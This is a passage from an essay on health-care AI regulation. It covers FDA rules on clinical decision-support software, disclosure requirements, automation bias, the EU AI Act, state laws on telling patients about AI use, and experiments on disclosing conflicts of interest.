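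Two other studies suggest what hospitals can expect without a disclosure requirement. In 2022, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 of Epic's predictive models with published reporting guidelines and found that it typically covered about 39% of the recommended items. Paige Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, while the rest relied on someone else's evidence.

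Professional bodies disagreed about the proposal. RSNA, the radiologists' society, supported removing the requirement. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) warned that companies might sell previously required features as optional extras, and suggested a replacement with stricter oversight for riskier tools. The Medical Group Management Association, whose comments appear in Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*, feared that medical practices would have to evaluate tools themselves and bear more of the liability.

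Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to read the vendor's answers.

A government can also check a tool's results directly. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% had approval after human review. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. These were not necessarily errors, since some may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to leave to reviewers. But a description of the software could not have shown how much human review changed the results. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group,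 sued for the records.

### When is a decision tool a medical device?

ONC left the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA, but many decision tools fall outside the FDA's authority. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from medical equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
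3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms or X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how well it explains its results. The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to scores and recommendations based on medical records. The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance it issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier.

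According to the law firm Frier Levitt, software meets the fourth condition if it or its labelling states the intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and flag what is unknown, such as a missing test result.

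The FDA also considers automation bias. Professionals are more likely to defer to software when it is highly automated or when they have little time to consider anything else. The 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has moved this concern to the fourth condition, reasoning that someone who must act at once may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review notes that one passage in the new guidance still mentions the concern under the third condition, perhaps by oversight.

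The move fits the law better but probably changes few outcomes. Covington points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". COMPOSER, the San Diego tool, predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead, which may leave a nurse time to examine the patient and read the chart, while an alert about a patient whose blood pressure is already collapsing leaves no time for either.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes another change, which makes it easier for software that gives a single recommendation to qualify for exemption. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now accepts a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Developers no longer have to add pointless alternatives, but they can also decide when a doctor has nothing else to consider. A developer should not have made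 that decision for Alice, the cancer patient who hoped to see her grandchild born.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the January 6 version without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that the text never mentions artificial intelligence, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

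### Can anyone independently review an opaque model?

A neural network that predicts sepsis from medical records could come with everything the guidance recommends. Its developer can describe the training data and test results, and the screen can show that a patient's blood test is missing. A doctor who reads all this still won't know why the network put that patient's risk at 40%.

Whether that satisfies the law depends on what counts as the basis for a recommendation. If evidence that the tool generally works is enough, an opaque model can pass. But such evidence gives a doctor grounds to accept the output without checking it, and the exemption is for tools that doctors are not meant to rely on primarily. If the basis means why the model made a particular recommendation, the developer would have to supply a post hoc explanation, which can be incomplete or misleading.

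A more practical reading is that the doctor must be able to check the recommendation by other means. For example, a doctor can look up a guideline that a large language model cites, even if nobody understands how the model selected it. An opaque tool can still qualify if the professional has enough evidence, skill and time to reach a separate judgment. This also fits the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, since a doctor may have time to review a score on a ward round but not during a resuscitation.

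The condition is awkward for very accurate systems such as MAI-DxO, because a doctor who treated their diagnoses only as suggestions would often do worse than one who relied on them. For such a system, trials measuring patient outcomes would protect patients better than inviting doctors to review its reasoning.

A tool can be regulated as a device without having gone through such trials. The Regulatory Review reports that fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared were supported by randomised trials. Most of the public summaries filed under the FDA's most common clearance route lack details of the study's design, size or patients. Hospitals therefore need to ask for evidence about regulated tools too.

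### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, as well as systems for emergency patient triage and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits and services, including health care.

Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must give that organisation instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and how well the system works for particular groups of people. Much of this resembles the American source attributes, but Article 13 does not list funding.

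Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

Knowing that a tool can err may not do much to prevent over-reliance. Training in AI did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following planted errors, and students in Skitka's study over-relied on an aid that they knew could fail. The power to override a tool is more promising, provided that the employer lets staff use it. An override button gives no real power to a nurse whose hospital's protocol turns an alert into an order for fluids.

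Organisations that use systems to decide on benefits or triage must also tell people that the system is being used in decisions about them, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties do not cover every medical device, so a woman whose mammogram is read with AI may have no right under the Act to be told.

The Act also has a gap, because its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people. The algorithm that cut Tammy Dobbs's care in Arkansas was of that kind, so these duties would probably not have applied to it.

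As passed, the Act applied the high-risk rules to triage and benefits systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates in the 2024 text therefore need checking against later amendments.

### Telling patients

American patients have no general federal right to know that a decision tool contributed to their care. Some states have created narrower rights.

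| Law | When patients must be told | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information and no licensed professional reviewed it | January 2025 |
| Texas, SB 1188 | A practitioner used AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on their records | September 2025 |
| Texas, HB 149 | A provider used AI in relation to their care or treatment | January 2026 |

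California's notice must also explain how to reach a human. The state exempts messages that a professional has read, which assumes that reading catches errors. In a 2025 simulation led by Joshua Biro, 20 primary care doctors used AI drafts, some with planted errors, to answer patients' messages, and most of the doctors missed each error. The Texas laws have no such exemption. A practitioner there must both review the AI's work and tell the patient about it.

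Notices of this kind tend to lower trust. In a study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed more than 2,000 people the same answers to medical questions, labelled as coming from either a doctor, AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, and were somewhat less willing to follow it.

Disclosure can have only a small effect on patients' satisfaction. In a 2025 survey at Duke University's health system, patients slightly preferred messages drafted by AI to those written by doctors. They were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written a message, but more than three-quarters were satisfied either way.

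The advice in Reis and colleagues' study was the same under every label, so the lower ratings can't have reflected its quality. Telling people only that "we used AI" makes them more sceptical of good and bad tools alike. It may also tempt hospitals to disclose as little as the law allows. A patient can still have a right to know, and a notice is more useful if it explains what the tool did and who can review the decision. Tammy Dobbs already knew that a computer had set her hours, but she had no way to find the mistake.

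### Does it help to know who paid?

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed its value with a suggestion from an adviser who had a closer look. The researchers paid some advisers for the participant's accuracy and others for getting the participant to guess high. They told some participants whose advisers were paid for high guesses about that arrangement.

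| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

With disclosure, people guessed about $6 below the adviser's suggestion instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which more than cancelled out the extra caution. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and the people they advised earned less.

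Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their partners to discount what they said. Others may have felt free to mislead once their partners had fair warning. The partners had no good way to tell how much to discount the advice.

Later results are mixed. The same researchers found the pattern again in experiments published in 2011, but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private. A doctor using a decision tool alone should therefore feel little of this pressure, but a patient sitting opposite the doctor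 might feel a great deal.

To test how physicians respond to funding disclosures, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent internists summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funder. The physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when its maker was the stated funder as when the National Institutes of Health was. They discounted rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones. If a decision tool carried a label naming its sponsor, doctors might likewise reject its good advice along with the bad.

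Disclosure may do more good by changing how sellers behave. In experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them turned it down when they would have to disclose it. Practice Fusion's staff might have found their opioid alert much harder to sell if each doctor had seen the words "paid for by the manufacturer". But a company can escape this pressure by hiding the payment, as Practice Fusion did. Prosecutors charged the company under the federal law against kickbacks, which HTI-5 leaves in place. They can use that law to punish a hidden payment once investigators find it, but it gives hospitals no routine way to ask who paid for an alert.
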